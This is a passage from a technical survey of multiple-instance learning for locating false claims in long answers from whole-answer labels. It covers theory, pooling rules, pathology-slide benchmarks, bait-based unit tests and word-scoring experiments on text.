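Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved the best-known positive result. They assume that all the instances (here, claims) in all the bags (answers) are independent draws from one distribution. A learner can then pick a random claim from each answer and give it the answer's label. The only possible error is labeling a true claim from a flawed answer "false". Because the draws are independent, every true claim has the same chance of this error. The problem becomes learning with one-sided random noise, which is well studied, and anything learnable with that noise is learnable from bags.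 Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces*, point out that this includes every problem for which anyone has found an efficient PAC-learning algorithm.

But independence is an unrealistic assumption for text, because it would make a sentence about polonium as likely in an answer about Napoleon as in one about Marie Curie.

Without independence, learning can be intractable. Sabato and Tishby cite a result by Auer and colleagues about axis-parallel rectangles, which are rules that set an allowed range for each feature. Dietterich and colleagues used such rules for musks. If bags can have any distribution, no algorithm can learn these rectangles in time polynomial in both bag size and the number of features, unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal. Most computer scientists think they aren't. Doran and Ray point out that the proof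 relies on bags in which some negative instances appear only alongside a positive one, as the forks do with the spoons.

Diochnos and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any linear boundary fits all the labels in a set of labelled bags, each with three or more instances, is NP-complete. These are worst-case results, and heuristics often do much better on ordinary data.

Doran and Ray replace independence with a weaker condition. They treat each bag as a probability distribution from which the learner sees a sample. For answers, their condition is that false claims never appear in clean answers, while any true claim, when it appears, has at least some fixed chance $\gamma > 0$ of being in a clean answer. The number of labelled claims needed is then at most of the order of

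$$\frac{1}{\epsilon\gamma}\left(d\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate on claims, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is. The learner looks only at rules that call every claim from a clean answer true. Among these, it picks the one that calls the most claims from flawed answers false.

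In the Sceaux example, $\gamma$ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. For true claims, $\gamma$ is 0.05 when the chemist is little known and 0.8 when the chemist is famous, so the bound on the number of examples is at least 16 times as high for little-known chemists.

Ranking claims is easier than classifying them, and a reviewer with limited time needs a ranking. Doran and Ray show that one can rank claims by giving each claim its answer's label and training an ordinary classifier. With enough data and suitable features, a claim's score approaches the share of its appearances that are in flawed answers. That share is 1 for a false claim and at most $1-\gamma$ for a true one, so false claims rank above true ones. The first round of mi-SVM works the same way, and under these conditions its later rounds of relabelling aren't needed to rank the claims correctly.

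Doran and Ray also prove that a claim scorer's error rate on bags is at most its error rate on instances times the largest bag size. If the scorer has a 1% error rate on claims, the bound allows an error rate of up to 50% on 50-claim answers.

Sabato and Tishby study detection directly, and their result looks much more encouraging for long answers. For bags of up to $r$ instances, the VC dimension of the bag-level rules is at most

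$$\max\{16,\; 2d\log_2(2er)\}.$$

The number of labels needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length. Going from 50 claims to 200 raises the bound by 25%. Diochnos and colleagues give a short proof of the bound. A set of $s$ bags contains at most $rs$ instances, and rules of VC dimension $d$ can label that many instances in at most $(ers/d)^d$ ways. The instance labels determine the bag labels, so the rules can produce all $2^s$ patterns of bag labels only if $2^s \le (ers/d)^d$, which limits $s$ to the order of $d\log r$.

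Sabato and Tishby make clear that this theorem doesn't apply to localization. It also holds when detection is trivial. For example, if 98% of long answers are flawed, a program that always outputs "flawed" is right 98% of the time even though it has learned nothing about claims.

### Deep models

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, ask which pooling rules let a neural network that can learn about bags also learn about instances. They conclude that pooling instance scores by maximum or mean works if the instances are independent, and that pooling features doesn't work, with or without attention weights. This fits Raff and Holt's unit tests of deep MIL models. When instances depend on each other, only conjunctive pooling works. With this rule, the network scores each instance from its own features and then takes an attention-weighted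 average of the scores.

Their experiments are consistent with this. Each bag held ten handwritten digits, and its label depended on which digits occurred together. Ordinary attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.95 for bags but 0.73 for single digits. TransMIL, which uses a transformer to mix information between instances, had 0.96 for bags but 0.54 for digits, barely above chance. Conjunctive pooling had 0.95 for both.

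The positive theorem is hard to accept as stated, though. It covers dependent instances without restriction, so it should cover Sabato and Tishby's case in which every bag is positive. A model can learn to classify those bags perfectly by always predicting "positive", and no pooling rule can recover instance labels that the data doesn't determine. Part of the explanation may be that Jang and Kwon define the training data for an instance as the instance paired with its *bag's* label. Their proof also treats the loss of a weighted average as equal to the weighted average of the losses, which is false for the usual log loss. For two equally weighted claims with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in a flawed answer, the loss of the average score is 0.69, while the average of the two losses is 1.20. Conjunctive pooling is also the kind of attention that produced the false bus detections in Wang and colleagues'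 recording.

The negative theorems also seem too strong if "not learnable" means that localization must fail. Jang and Kwon conclude that a model can't learn about instances if a recurrent network extracts their features, because each feature then contains information about other instances. By the same argument, no detector that reads a language model's hidden states could locate errors. Yet the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained with max pooling learned to locate the start and end of each sound in a recording. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), who apply the framework to pathology slides in *LadderMIL*, conclude more cautiously that learning to classify bags doesn't guarantee accurate classification of instances.

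The most useful practical lesson is probably to have the attention weights, rather than the predictions, use context. On a set of web-traffic records, Jang and Kwon gave the model each moment's position in the sequence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ranking of moments improved from 0.68 to 0.73 when only the attention weights used this information and fell to 0.64 when only the predictions used it.

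### Long answers are rarely clean

Most of these results depend on clean answers, which become scarcer as answers get longer. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with $r$ claims is clean with probability $0.98^r$.

| Claims per answer | Clean answers | Information in one label | Information needed to name one claim | True claims cleared per 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
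| 10 | 82% | 0.69 bits | 3.3 bits | 817 |
| 50 | 36% | 0.95 bits | 5.6 bits | 1,821 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 0.13 bits | 7.6 bits | 352 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The label of a 200-claim answer carries only 0.13 bits because it is almost always "flawed". Identifying one claim out of 200 takes 7.6 bits, and an answer of that length has four false claims on average. The last column counts the claims that clean labels show to be true. A hundred labels on 200-claim answers cover 20,000 claims but show only about 350 of them to be true.

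Doran and Ray's condition leads to the same conclusion. With independent claims, $\gamma = 0.98^{r-1}$, the chance that all the other claims in the answer are true. This is 0.37 for 50 claims and 0.018 for 200, so their bound on the number of examples is at least 21 times as high for the longer answers.

Errors in real answers tend to cluster, which makes clean answers more common but doesn't necessarily help identify false claims. Suppose that half of all 200-claim answers are on easy topics, with 0.2% of claims false, and half are on hard topics, with 3.8% false. The average is still 2%, but now about a third of the answers are clean, almost all of them on easy topics. Only about one in 2,200 appearances of a true claim about a hard topic is in a clean answer, so a model learns very little about which claims on hard topics are true.

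Differences in answer length can also make true claims look false. At a 2% error rate per claim, a true claim has a 17% chance of appearing alongside a false one in a 10-claim answer and a 98% chance in a 200-claim answer. Minor dates and side remarks that appear only in long answers will therefore look suspect, even if they are as reliable as other claims. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* mentions unequal bag sizes as a general reason why the best classifier for bags may not be the best for instances.

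### Learning across answers

Learning from long answers is still possible because the same scorer applies to every answer. Each label only has to provide a little evidence about which scorers are better, even if it doesn't identify the false claim in its own answer. Together, many labels can provide enough evidence to find a good scorer, which can then pick out one false claim among 200.

If all false claims share one feature, and 999 irrelevant features are equally common, finding the right feature takes about 10 bits of information. If 2% of claims have the feature, this requires at least 11 labels on 50-claim answers, or 78 on 200-claim answers. *Reducing Label Complexity by Learning From Bags* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2010) reports an experiment of this kind, with 1,000 features and between 11 and 23 labels. Labelling whole bags of items led to fewer mistakes on single items than labelling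 items one at a time, even when 20% of the items were positive.

They also derive the best bag size, which is about $-1/\ln(1-\alpha)$, or roughly $1/\alpha$, when a share $\alpha$ of items is positive and the target error is small. At that size, 63% of bags are positive. If 2% of claims are false, the best size is about 50 claims. At the 12.7% error rate that OpenAI reported for o3, it would be about seven.

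To see why the middle is best, take a scorer that misses a quarter of the false claims and wrongly flags an equal number of true ones. If 2% of claims are false, it misjudges 1% of claims. If it calls an answer flawed whenever it flags a claim, it gives the wrong verdict on 16% of 50-claim answers but only 2.3% of 200-claim answers. A single error rarely changes the verdict on a long answer, because the scorer has usually flagged another claim in it. Detecting a bad scorer therefore takes far fewer labels with 50-claim answers than with 200-claim answers.

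The analysis assumes that items are independent and that a label takes the same effort however many items it covers. Under those assumptions, it guarantees a saving in labels only if fewer than about 4% of items are positive, although the experiments showed savings at higher rates. The equal-effort assumption is realistic for a program that passes or fails its tests, but a human reader takes longer to check a 200-claim answer than a 10-claim one.

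### Splitting long answers

A reviewer who already reads all of a 200-claim answer could give a separate verdict on each quarter of it. At the assumed 2% error rate, the four verdicts together provide about 3.8 bits of information and confirm 73 claims on average, compared with 0.13 bits and 3.5 claims for a single verdict on the whole answer. Twenty verdicts on ten claims each would provide 13.7 bits and confirm 163 claims on average. Splitting the answer can also separate claims that always occur together. If the wedding date is in one part and the town, Sceaux, is in another, a clean label on the second part shows that the town is correct.

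However, each part needs its own verdict. Copying the whole answer's label onto its parts adds no information, and it would mislabel the roughly 35% of 50-claim parts of flawed answers that contain no error. Sometimes the parts can't be judged separately, as when the only evidence is that a program failed. Splitting can also hide a conflict between two parts that are each fine alone.

Sabato, Srebro and Tishby build their bags from randomly drawn items, and in principle one could build bags from claims drawn at random from many answers. This would stop true claims about little-known chemists from appearing mainly alongside false ones. But someone would have to check these artificial mixtures, because test results and user complaints exist only for real answers.

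### Where the standard assumption fails

So far, an answer has been flawed exactly when it contains a false claim, and the label has always been right. Both can fail in several ways:

- Two statements conflict only with each other. A travel plan gives Rome five days in its summary and six in its schedule, and either would be fine alone.
- The answer leaves something out. It gives the correct dose of a drug but doesn't mention that the drug is dangerous in pregnancy.
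- True parts make a misleading whole. An answer reports that crime fell after a mayor took office in 2019, when it had been falling just as fast since 2010.
- The label means "too many errors". A reviewer who tolerates up to 10% false claims passes a 50-claim answer that has five.
- The reviewer misses an error. Nobody notices the wrong wedding date, and the Curie answer enters the training data as clean.

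An answer can be flawed even when no single claim in it is false, because its claims conflict, it omits something, or it is misleading as a whole. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) gives the example of a beach photograph, which needs both water and sand, so no single segment is "beach". Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning*, describe a generalized form of MIL for such cases, where a bag is positive only if it contains instances of each of several concepts. For conflicts, one could treat each pair of claims as an instance, but a 200-claim answer has 19,900 pairs. An omission can't be traced to any instance, because the missing content is not in the answer.

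These answers do limited harm to what the model learns about other claims. Doran and Ray's theorem on instances allows positive bags with no positive instance, as long as the true claims in them also appear often enough in clean answers. The model will still wrongly identify some claim in each such answer as false.

A tolerance for errors is more damaging because it puts false claims into answers labelled clean. It is manageable if the reviewers state their rule, because the rule can then be built into the model. Sabato and Tishby's theory of detection allows any rule that turns instance labels into a bag label, as long as the learner knows the rule. *Learning from Majority Label* (2025), for example, studies bags labelled with the most common class among their instances.

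Missed errors also cause some answers with false claims to be labeled clean, which affects some methods more than others. Suppose reviewers notice each error with 80% probability. If answers have 50 claims and a 2% error rate, an answer containing a particular true claim is labeled clean 45% of the time, and an answer containing a particular false claim 9% of the time. Ranking claims by how often their answers are labeled flawed still puts them in the right order. But Doran and Ray's stricter method, which accepts every claim from a clean answer as true, would probably fail, because a false claim that appears in 20 answers has an 85% chance of appearing in at least one that is labeled clean.

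Even the ranking fails if reviewers miss some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose they overlook a plausible-sounding mistake half the time, and it is always the only error in the answers that contain it. Those answers get a clean label 50% of the time, compared with 5% for answers containing true claims about little-known chemists. A perfectly trained model would rank the true claims as more suspect than the mistake, and more data of the same kind would reinforce that ranking.

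False alarms do less harm. If reviewers wrongly flag a random 10% of clean answers, $\gamma$ falls by a tenth and the model needs slightly more data. Luan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Instance Learning with One Side Label Noise*, observe that labelling a bag is more complicated than labelling an instance. For long answers, this difficulty most affects the clean labels, whose accuracy matters most. With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, about 40 of every 1,000 answers with 200 claims would get a clean label, but only 18 of those would contain no errors. Checking those 40 answers again would probably improve the training data more than collecting another thousand labels.

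## Tests on molecules, tissue slides and constructed data

Checking whether a trained model identifies the right instance requires knowing which instance is right. Crystallographers know this for a few molecules, pathologists have outlined the tumour on some tissue slides, and experimenters chose the right instances themselves in artificial bags.

### Molecules with a known binding shape

The Musk benchmark, which MIL researchers have used since 1997, can't test whether a method finds the shape that binds, because its labels don't record which shape that is. The published accuracies are therefore for detection alone. Each of its two sets has only about 100 molecules, so classifying one more molecule correctly raises accuracy by about a percentage point.

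Fu, Nan and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of multiple-instance learning in drug activity prediction*, did check the shapes, using molecules that inhibit an enzyme called GSK-3. They collected 524 molecules, labelled each as a strong or weak binder, and trained a MIL classifier that classified 86% of the held-out molecules correctly. For 12 of the strong binders, X-ray crystallography had already revealed the shape the molecule takes inside the enzyme. Fu and colleagues added this shape to the computer-generated ones in the molecule's bag and looked at how much it contributed to the classifier's prediction.

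The true shape ranked first for five molecules, second for three, third for one and sixth for one. It contributed nothing for the other two. Random guessing would have put the true shape first for one or two of the 12, because several bags were tiny (one had only two shapes). The classifier located binding shapes better than chance, but it did worst on the largest bags. The two molecules whose true shape contributed nothing were among the three most flexible, with 121 and 138 shapes.

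The test was also easier because the true shape was always in the bag, whereas software that splits an answer into claims can drop the false one. The true shapes may also have been easier to pick out because they came from crystals, while the rest came from a simulation.

### Slide accuracy and tile accuracy

Pathologists have much more data. *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella, Hanna and colleagues, 2019) used 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, covering prostate cancer, a common skin cancer, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The labels were the diagnoses in the hospital's records, and nobody outlined tumours for training. In each round, the model scored every tile, then trained on only the top-ranked tiles from each slide.

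When each slide was given the score of its highest-scoring tile, AUROC on test slides was 0.986 for prostate, 0.986 for skin and 0.965 for lymph nodes. A recurrent network that processed the most suspicious tiles together raised the prostate figure to 0.991 but made no significant difference to the other two. The prostate result is impressive because the tumour sometimes covers less than 1% of the tissue, but it required many labelled slides. Campanella and colleagues measured error after training on different numbers of prostate slides, from 100 to 8,000, and concluded that good performance generally needs at least 10,000.

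All of these AUROCs are for slides. There is some evidence that the tile scores were sensible too, since high-scoring tiles formed clusters that contained malignant glands. But this doesn't show how often the top-scoring tile in a positive slide was tumour.

The usual test of that is CAMELYON16, a public set of 400 lymph node slides on which pathologists outlined the tumours. Its training part has 110 slides with tumour and 160 without. Researchers typically train on the slide labels and keep the outlines for scoring. (The outlines aren't exhaustive, as Campanella and colleagues note, so some apparent false alarms may be real tumour.)

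Wu and colleagues report AUROC for both slides and tiles. Their baseline is CLAM-SB, an attention model whose attention scores serve as tile scores. They then add a second training stage, in which they give the tiles with the most attention in each slide the slide's label and train the attention network to classify them. They begin with the top 5% of tiles and go up to 20% if progress stalls. They make the same comparison on artificial slides assembled from patches of known tissue and on bags of handwritten digits.

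| Data | Bags, baseline | Instances, baseline | Bags, with second stage | Instances, with second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 slides | 0.905 | 0.717 | 0.953 | 0.940 |
| Artificial slides | 0.997 | 0.338 | 1.000 | 0.605 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.924 | 0.476 | 0.925 | 0.865 |

On the artificial slides, detection was nearly perfect, but the tile ranking was worse than chance. A ranking can be backwards because attention weights don't show whether a tile raises or lowers the prediction. The second stage used no new labels, and on CAMELYON16 it closed almost the whole gap, so the slide labels must have contained much more information about tiles than the baseline had extracted. But on the artificial slides, localization remained poor even when every slide was classified correctly.

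The exact values for CAMELYON16 are doubtful because Wu and colleagues report a slide AUROC of 0.755 in their main comparison for what looks like the same baseline with the same image features.

Even a tile AUROC can be misleading. A program that gave every tile the true label of its slide would locate nothing, but it would rank every tumour tile above all tiles from clean slides and level with the healthy tiles from tumour slides. If the slides had the same mix as the training set and similar numbers of tiles, and tumour was a small part of the tissue, this program would have an AUROC of about 0.80 over all tiles together. The baseline's 0.717 is below that, and the final model's 0.940 is well above it. So if Wu and colleagues ranked tiles from all slides together, their final model does separate tumour from the healthy tissue beside it. Anyone reporting a claim-level AUROC for long answers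 should also report the AUROC of a program that gives every claim the true label of its answer, or compute the AUROC within each flawed answer.

Results also depend heavily on the image features. Wu and colleagues tested many models with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs and with features from GigaPath, a network trained on pathology images. With GigaPath features, the slide AUROC on CAMELYON16 rose from 0.62 to 0.94 for plain attention pooling but stayed at 0.63 for TransMIL. Because better features helped some models greatly and others hardly at all, a poor result for one MIL method on one set of features is weak evidence about MIL in general.

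*Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) scores the marked regions directly. On CAMELYON16, TransMIL has a specificity of 0.999, meaning that it left 99.9% of the healthy tissue unmarked. Its Dice score, which uses the same formula as character F1 but counts tiles, was only 0.103. Specificity can be high while Dice is low because tumour is rare. Suppose that 100 of a slide's 10,000 tiles contain tumour, and a model marks 15 tiles, of which six are tumour. Its specificity is 0.999 and its Dice score is 0.10. A detector of false claims that hardly ever flagged anything would also have high specificity, even if it missed most of the false claims.

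TransMIL did better on a third measure, FROC, scoring 0.487. FROC is the average share of tumour deposits that a model finds at several permitted rates of false alarms per slide. A model doesn't have to cover a whole deposit to find it, so FROC can be moderate when Dice is poor. FROC is probably the best of the three measures for long answers, since a reviewer mainly wants to know how many of the false claims they would find if they accepted one or two false alarms per answer.

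FROC values from different papers aren't always comparable. *ASMIL* (2026) follows the official rules by averaging over six rates, from 0.25 to 8 false alarms per slide. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) adds a stricter seventh rate of 0.125. Its model, ResTopoMIL, beat the best alternative by 0.062 on FROC and 0.076 on Dice, but the paper gives no estimate of how much these figures vary between training runs. The thresholds for marking tissue were set using validation slides with outlined tumours, so the Dice scores depended on some outlines as well as slide labels.

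### What a heatmap marks

Most of these models come with a heatmap of attention or tile scores. Pathologists want the heatmap to show the tumour, while developers want it to show what the model relied on, which may not be the tumour.

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested whether heatmaps show what the model relied on by deleting tiles. If the model relies on the highlighted tiles, its verdict should stay the same when only those tiles are kept and change when they are removed. Averaged over nine models and nine data sets, keeping only the tiles with the most attention lowered F1 for whole slides by 0.078, a larger drop than the 0.033 from removing them.

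Part of the reason is that slides contain a lot of redundant evidence. In BRACS, a set of breast slides, Li and Su looked for small groups of tiles that were each enough to preserve the model's prediction, with a drop in probability of at most 0.05. With groups of eight tiles, 73% of slides had at least two such groups with no tile in common, and half had at least three. Using only the eight tiles with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.077, compared with 0.018 for the best groups and 0.176 for eight random tiles.

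ResTopoMIL's heatmaps did better on a similar test in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness*. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tiles cut slide AUROC from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing a random 10% cut it only to 0.961. Keeping only the top 10% gave 0.903. The highlighted tissue mattered to the prediction, but detection was still fairly good with only the other 90% of tiles.

A deletion test is likely to work better on an answer with one error. If a detector correctly flags the answer because of the false claim, deleting that claim should change the verdict to clean, because no other error remains. The test would still show only what the detector relies on, which may not be the error. If a detector relied on any mention of a prize, deleting the prize would change its verdict, and the heatmap would highlight the prize even if the false claim were elsewhere.

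Researchers plant a cue so that they know what a model should be relying on. *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (2024) describes experiments that altered some tiles so that the alteration correlated with the slide label, then checked whether attention fell on the altered tiles. It generally did, but how reliably depended on the type and number of planted cues. This is decent evidence that heatmaps can expose a shortcut, and it also shows that a bright spot may be one. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) used constructed bags, in which the important instances are known, to measure how often attention is misleading. It recommends combining the explanations of several models instead of trusting one.

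Recent papers mostly accept that plain attention is unreliable. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) argues that attention maps don't faithfully represent how a model reaches its decision. *CAR-MIL* (2026) tries to fix this by training a second set of attention weights that must change the prediction while staying close to the original weights. The reasoning is that if a small shift in attention changes the prediction, the shift should point to the tissue the prediction depends on. Attention was more reliable in its tests on constructed bags.

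A model can also attend to the right place and still make the wrong prediction. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks was to predict whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors. On one receptor-negative slide, CLAM-SB consistently focused on tumour cells but got the status wrong. Wu and colleagues' own model also attended to the surrounding tissue and got it right. An error detector could likewise focus on the wedding date without being able to tell that 1897 is wrong.

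### Raff and Holt's unit tests

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, asked whether popular MIL models are restricted to rules that fit the standard assumption, under which a bag is positive because of something it contains. A model violates this assumption if it treats a bag as positive because something is missing.

Their main test uses bags of random 16-number vectors. Every bag contains background vectors with values around zero. Positive bags also contain one to four positive vectors, which are a little harder to recognize. A third kind of vector, the bait, has every value close to −10. In training, the bait appears in every negative bag and no positive bag. In the test data, it appears in every positive bag and no negative bag, but the true rule stays the same.

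A model can sort the training bags by detecting positive vectors or by labeling a bag positive whenever the bait is absent. The second method is easier to learn, but it gives exactly the wrong answers on the test data.

A model with max pooling can't learn the second way. Let $s(x)$ be the score of an instance and $S(X)$ the score of a bag. Adding the bait $b$ to any bag gives

$$S(X \cup \{b\}) = \max\big(S(X),\, s(b)\big) \ge S(X),$$

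so the bait can never make a bag look cleaner. To give the negative training bags low scores, the model has to give low scores to both the background and the bait. The positive bags then get high scores only if the model has learned to recognize the positive vectors, which are still there at test time.

Noisy-or has the same protection, because an additional claim cannot lower the probability that at least one is false. Averages lack this protection. Adding a fifth claim with a score of zero to the four-claim Curie answer would lower its mean score from 0.26 to 0.21. Attention-weighted averages, including the conjunctive pooling that did so well in Jang and Kwon's experiments, are even more vulnerable, because the model can learn to put nearly all of its attention on the bait.

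Raff and Holt trained each deep model on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. A model fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 on the training data and below 0.5 on the test data. They added two tests for a more general kind of MIL, in which a bag is positive only if it contains two different signs. One uses the same bait. In the other, negative bags have one or two copies of a single sign during training and 35 to 40 at test time. This catches models that count suspicious instances without distinguishing between them.

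| Model | How it combines instances | Standard test | Two signs, bait | Two signs, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Highest instance score | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| MI-Net | Pools features, then scores | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | Weighted average of features | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | Transformer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | Network over a graph of instances | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
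| Hopfield | Attention-like memory | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |

The table shows AUROC on the test data. Of the five widely used deep models (all those in the table except mi-Net), four had a training AUROC of 1.000 on the standard test and a test AUROC of 0.000, so they ranked the positive test bags below the negative ones. Each of the four gives its final layers information from the whole bag, and nothing stops the model from using an absence as evidence. MI-Net does this by scoring pooled features, attention pooling by scoring a weighted average, and TransMIL and GNN-MIL by also passing information between instances. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as a fifth failure, but it barely learned anything, with a training AUROC of 0.495, so its result is weak evidence that it would use an absence in the same way.

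The older mi-Net passed the standard test, as did mi-SVM, MI-SVM and CausalMIL, a newer model that infers a label for each instance. mi-Net failed both tests with two signs, but it was not designed for the rule they use.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence about a model than failing them. SIL, which copies each bag's label onto its instances and trains an ordinary classifier, ignores the standard assumption but still had a test AUROC of 0.998. Raff and Holt take this as a sign that their tests can't certify a model. SIL may also have deserved to pass, since Doran and Ray proved that a classifier trained on copied labels can rank instances correctly.

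The bait is artificial, since no real feature is present in every clean slide and absent from every diseased one. A model that fails this test could therefore still do well in a hospital, and the good slide-level results for attention pooling support this. But weaker versions of the bait are common, and someone may add them on purpose. Raff and Holt describe attacks on malware detectors in which the attacker pads a malicious file with harmless content until it passes, which has worked against commercial antivirus software. A false claim surrounded by safe ones could get past an averaging detector in the same way.

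### The same test for text

A text version could start from answers whose claims people have already verified. The experimenter would plant one to four errors in half of the answers, using two kinds of error, such as wrong dates and wrong places. In the training set, only the clean answers would end with a fixed, harmless true sentence, perhaps that all dates follow the Gregorian calendar. In the test set, only the flawed answers would end with it. If a detector rates the flawed test answers as less likely to contain errors than the clean ones, it has learned to treat the absence of that sentence as an error.

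A detector that scores each claim separately and takes the maximum should pass, by the argument above. For a detector that reads hidden states, the position of the bait matters. In most language models information flows only forwards, so a bait sentence at the end leaves all the earlier states unchanged. Max pooling over tokens then still gives protection, provided the detector ignores the marker that ends the answer, whose state would reflect the bait. A bait sentence at the beginning can affect every later state. The scorer could then learn to give a high score to any token that shows no trace of the bait, and even max pooling could fail. Running the test with the bait in each position would show how much harm context mixing does.

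The reverse test, with the harmless sentence only in flawed training answers, would be unfair. Those labels are consistent with the sentence being the error, as they were with the town of Sceaux, and no pooling rule can fix that. In the fair version, the harmless sentence appears in clean answers, which shows that it is true.

Because the experimenter knows where the errors are, the test should also record how often the highest-scoring claim is a planted one.

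### How far slides resemble answers

The pathology results are the best evidence that labels on whole items can teach a model to find the right parts. But slides have several advantages over long answers.

Clean slides, which contain no cancer, are common. Negative slides outnumbered positive ones by about four to one in Campanella and colleagues' prostate data and three to one in their breast data, and 59% of the CAMELYON16 training slides are clean. Cancer is one disease that a patient either has or doesn't have, so a slide can have tens of thousands of tiles and still be clean, but an answer with even 200 claims is rarely free of false ones.

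The clean labels on slides are also much more reliable than a missing user complaint, though not perfect. When pathologists reviewed the errors that Campanella and colleagues' models made on a test set of 4,832 slides, they found 37 cases where the recorded diagnosis didn't match the slide. In some of these, the diagnosis covered tissue that wasn't on the scanned slide. The pathologists only reviewed slides where the model and the record disagreed, so there may have been more mismatches.

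Tiles are easier to score separately than claims. Pathology software normally computes each tile's features from that tile alone, so a high score refers to the tissue in it unless a later layer combines information across tiles. Hidden states already combine information from different parts of the text before they reach the detector. The *labels* of neighbouring tiles are strongly correlated because tumour grows in patches, but this mostly helps, since a pathologist sent to one tumour tile will see the rest of the tumour around it. A reviewer sent to a wrong date in an answer learns little about a wrong prize four paragraphs later.

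A tumour slide usually has many more positive instances than an answer with one false claim, even though the witness rates are similar. Tumour may cover less than 1% of a slide, but 1% of 10,000 tiles is 100 positive tiles. A detector can miss 90 of them and still find the tumour, and training gets many examples of the disease from one label. An answer with one false claim in 50 has a witness rate of 2%, but the detector has only that one claim to find. Having a single false claim also makes it risky to copy Wu and colleagues' second stage. The top 5% of 50 claims is two or three claims, so at least half of the "false" labels it assigned would be wrong.

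The largest difference between tissue slides and long answers is probably how much positive instances resemble each other. Malignant glands from different patients look similar enough to form clusters in a model's features, and networks trained on pathology images make them even easier to separate. False dates have no common appearance, and pooling can't give them one.

Du and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the unstable features that reduced their attention model to chance performance. They made the model assign the same label to several altered copies of each photograph, choosing the label that the copies jointly favoured. In their simulated data, this performed within 5% of training with a label on every photograph. Paraphrases could serve as the altered copies for text, since rewording "They married in 1897" leaves it just as false. However, agreement between paraphrases would only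 make the scores more consistent, and the paraphrases could agree on the wrong label.

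## Text experiments scored against marked errors

Several research groups have tested whether a model can learn to find the bad part of a text from whole-text labels. They trained on one label per text, then compared the parts the model flagged with the parts people had marked. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and used models small by today's standards. Most of the texts were single sentences.

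### Words from sentence labels

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, trained a network to classify sentences and then read off a score for each word. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and dividing them by their sum gives attention weights for combining the word features. The undivided scores don't have to add up to 1, so every word in a clean sentence can score low. Two extra loss terms pull the lowest score in each sentence towards 0 and the highest, as in max pooling, towards the sentence's label.

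In one task, a sentence from a scientific paper was positive if it contained a hedge such as "may" or "whether". In another, a sentence from an English learner's exam essay was positive if it contained a grammatical mistake. The network classified sentences with an F1 of 84.9 out of 100 for hedges and 85.1 for mistakes. Its word scores had an F1 of 73.3 for hedges but only 28.3 for mistakes. Similar networks trained on word labels reached 79.1 for hedges and 34.8 for mistakes.

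Hedges are easier because they come from a short list of words that nearly always express doubt, while a grammatical mistake depends on the words around it. Rei and Søgaard also tried scoring each word by how often it and the short phrases containing it appeared in positive sentences, which is close to the ranking method that Doran and Ray analysed. Rei and Søgaard measured the ranking by mean average precision, which is 100 when every marked word ranks above every other word. Counting scored 81.8 for hedges, not far below the network's 87.9. For mistakes it scored 37.8, compared with about 34 for random scores on the same essays. False claims also depend on context, so they are more like grammatical mistakes than hedges.

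In a third experiment, on tweets, the detector for positive sentiment gave a high score to the word "disappointing", because a negative word is good evidence that a tweet isn't positive. As with the attention weights described earlier, a high score showed that a word mattered to the verdict, but not whether it counted for or against a positive one.

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, put the same scoring layer on top of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. It classified hedged sentences slightly better than the older network, but its F1 for locating the hedge words fell to 8.5. In one example, it gave every word a score of 0.99. They attribute this to context mixing, which had spread the evidence across the whole sentence before it reached the scoring layer. Squaring the scores before dividing by their sum raised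 the F1 to 67.3. But they chose the exponent using development data with marked words, so this result also depended on a few word-level labels.

On the learners' mistakes, the squared version had an F1 of 33.3, almost as high as the 34.8 that the 2018 network reached with word labels. RoBERTa, the better pretrained model, made up for most of the lack of word labels, though it would probably have scored higher if trained on them. Neither F1 is impressive next to the 23.2 for random scores, which in effect mark half the words.

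### From sentences to documents

The same approach did much worse on long documents. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) applied it to film reviews using Longformer, a transformer built for long texts. Each review had one label, positive or negative, and people had marked the passages that supported it. The marked passages are not errors, but the learning problem has the same form.

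The model classified reviews with an F1 of about 93, but its word scores had an F1 of only 6.9 on positive reviews and 8.3 on negative ones, compared with 5.5 and 6.0 for random scores. One cause was that the two word-level terms in the loss act only on the highest and lowest scores in a document. Those scores cover a fair share of the words in a 15-word sentence, but in these documents only about 5% of tokens ever received a training signal from those terms.

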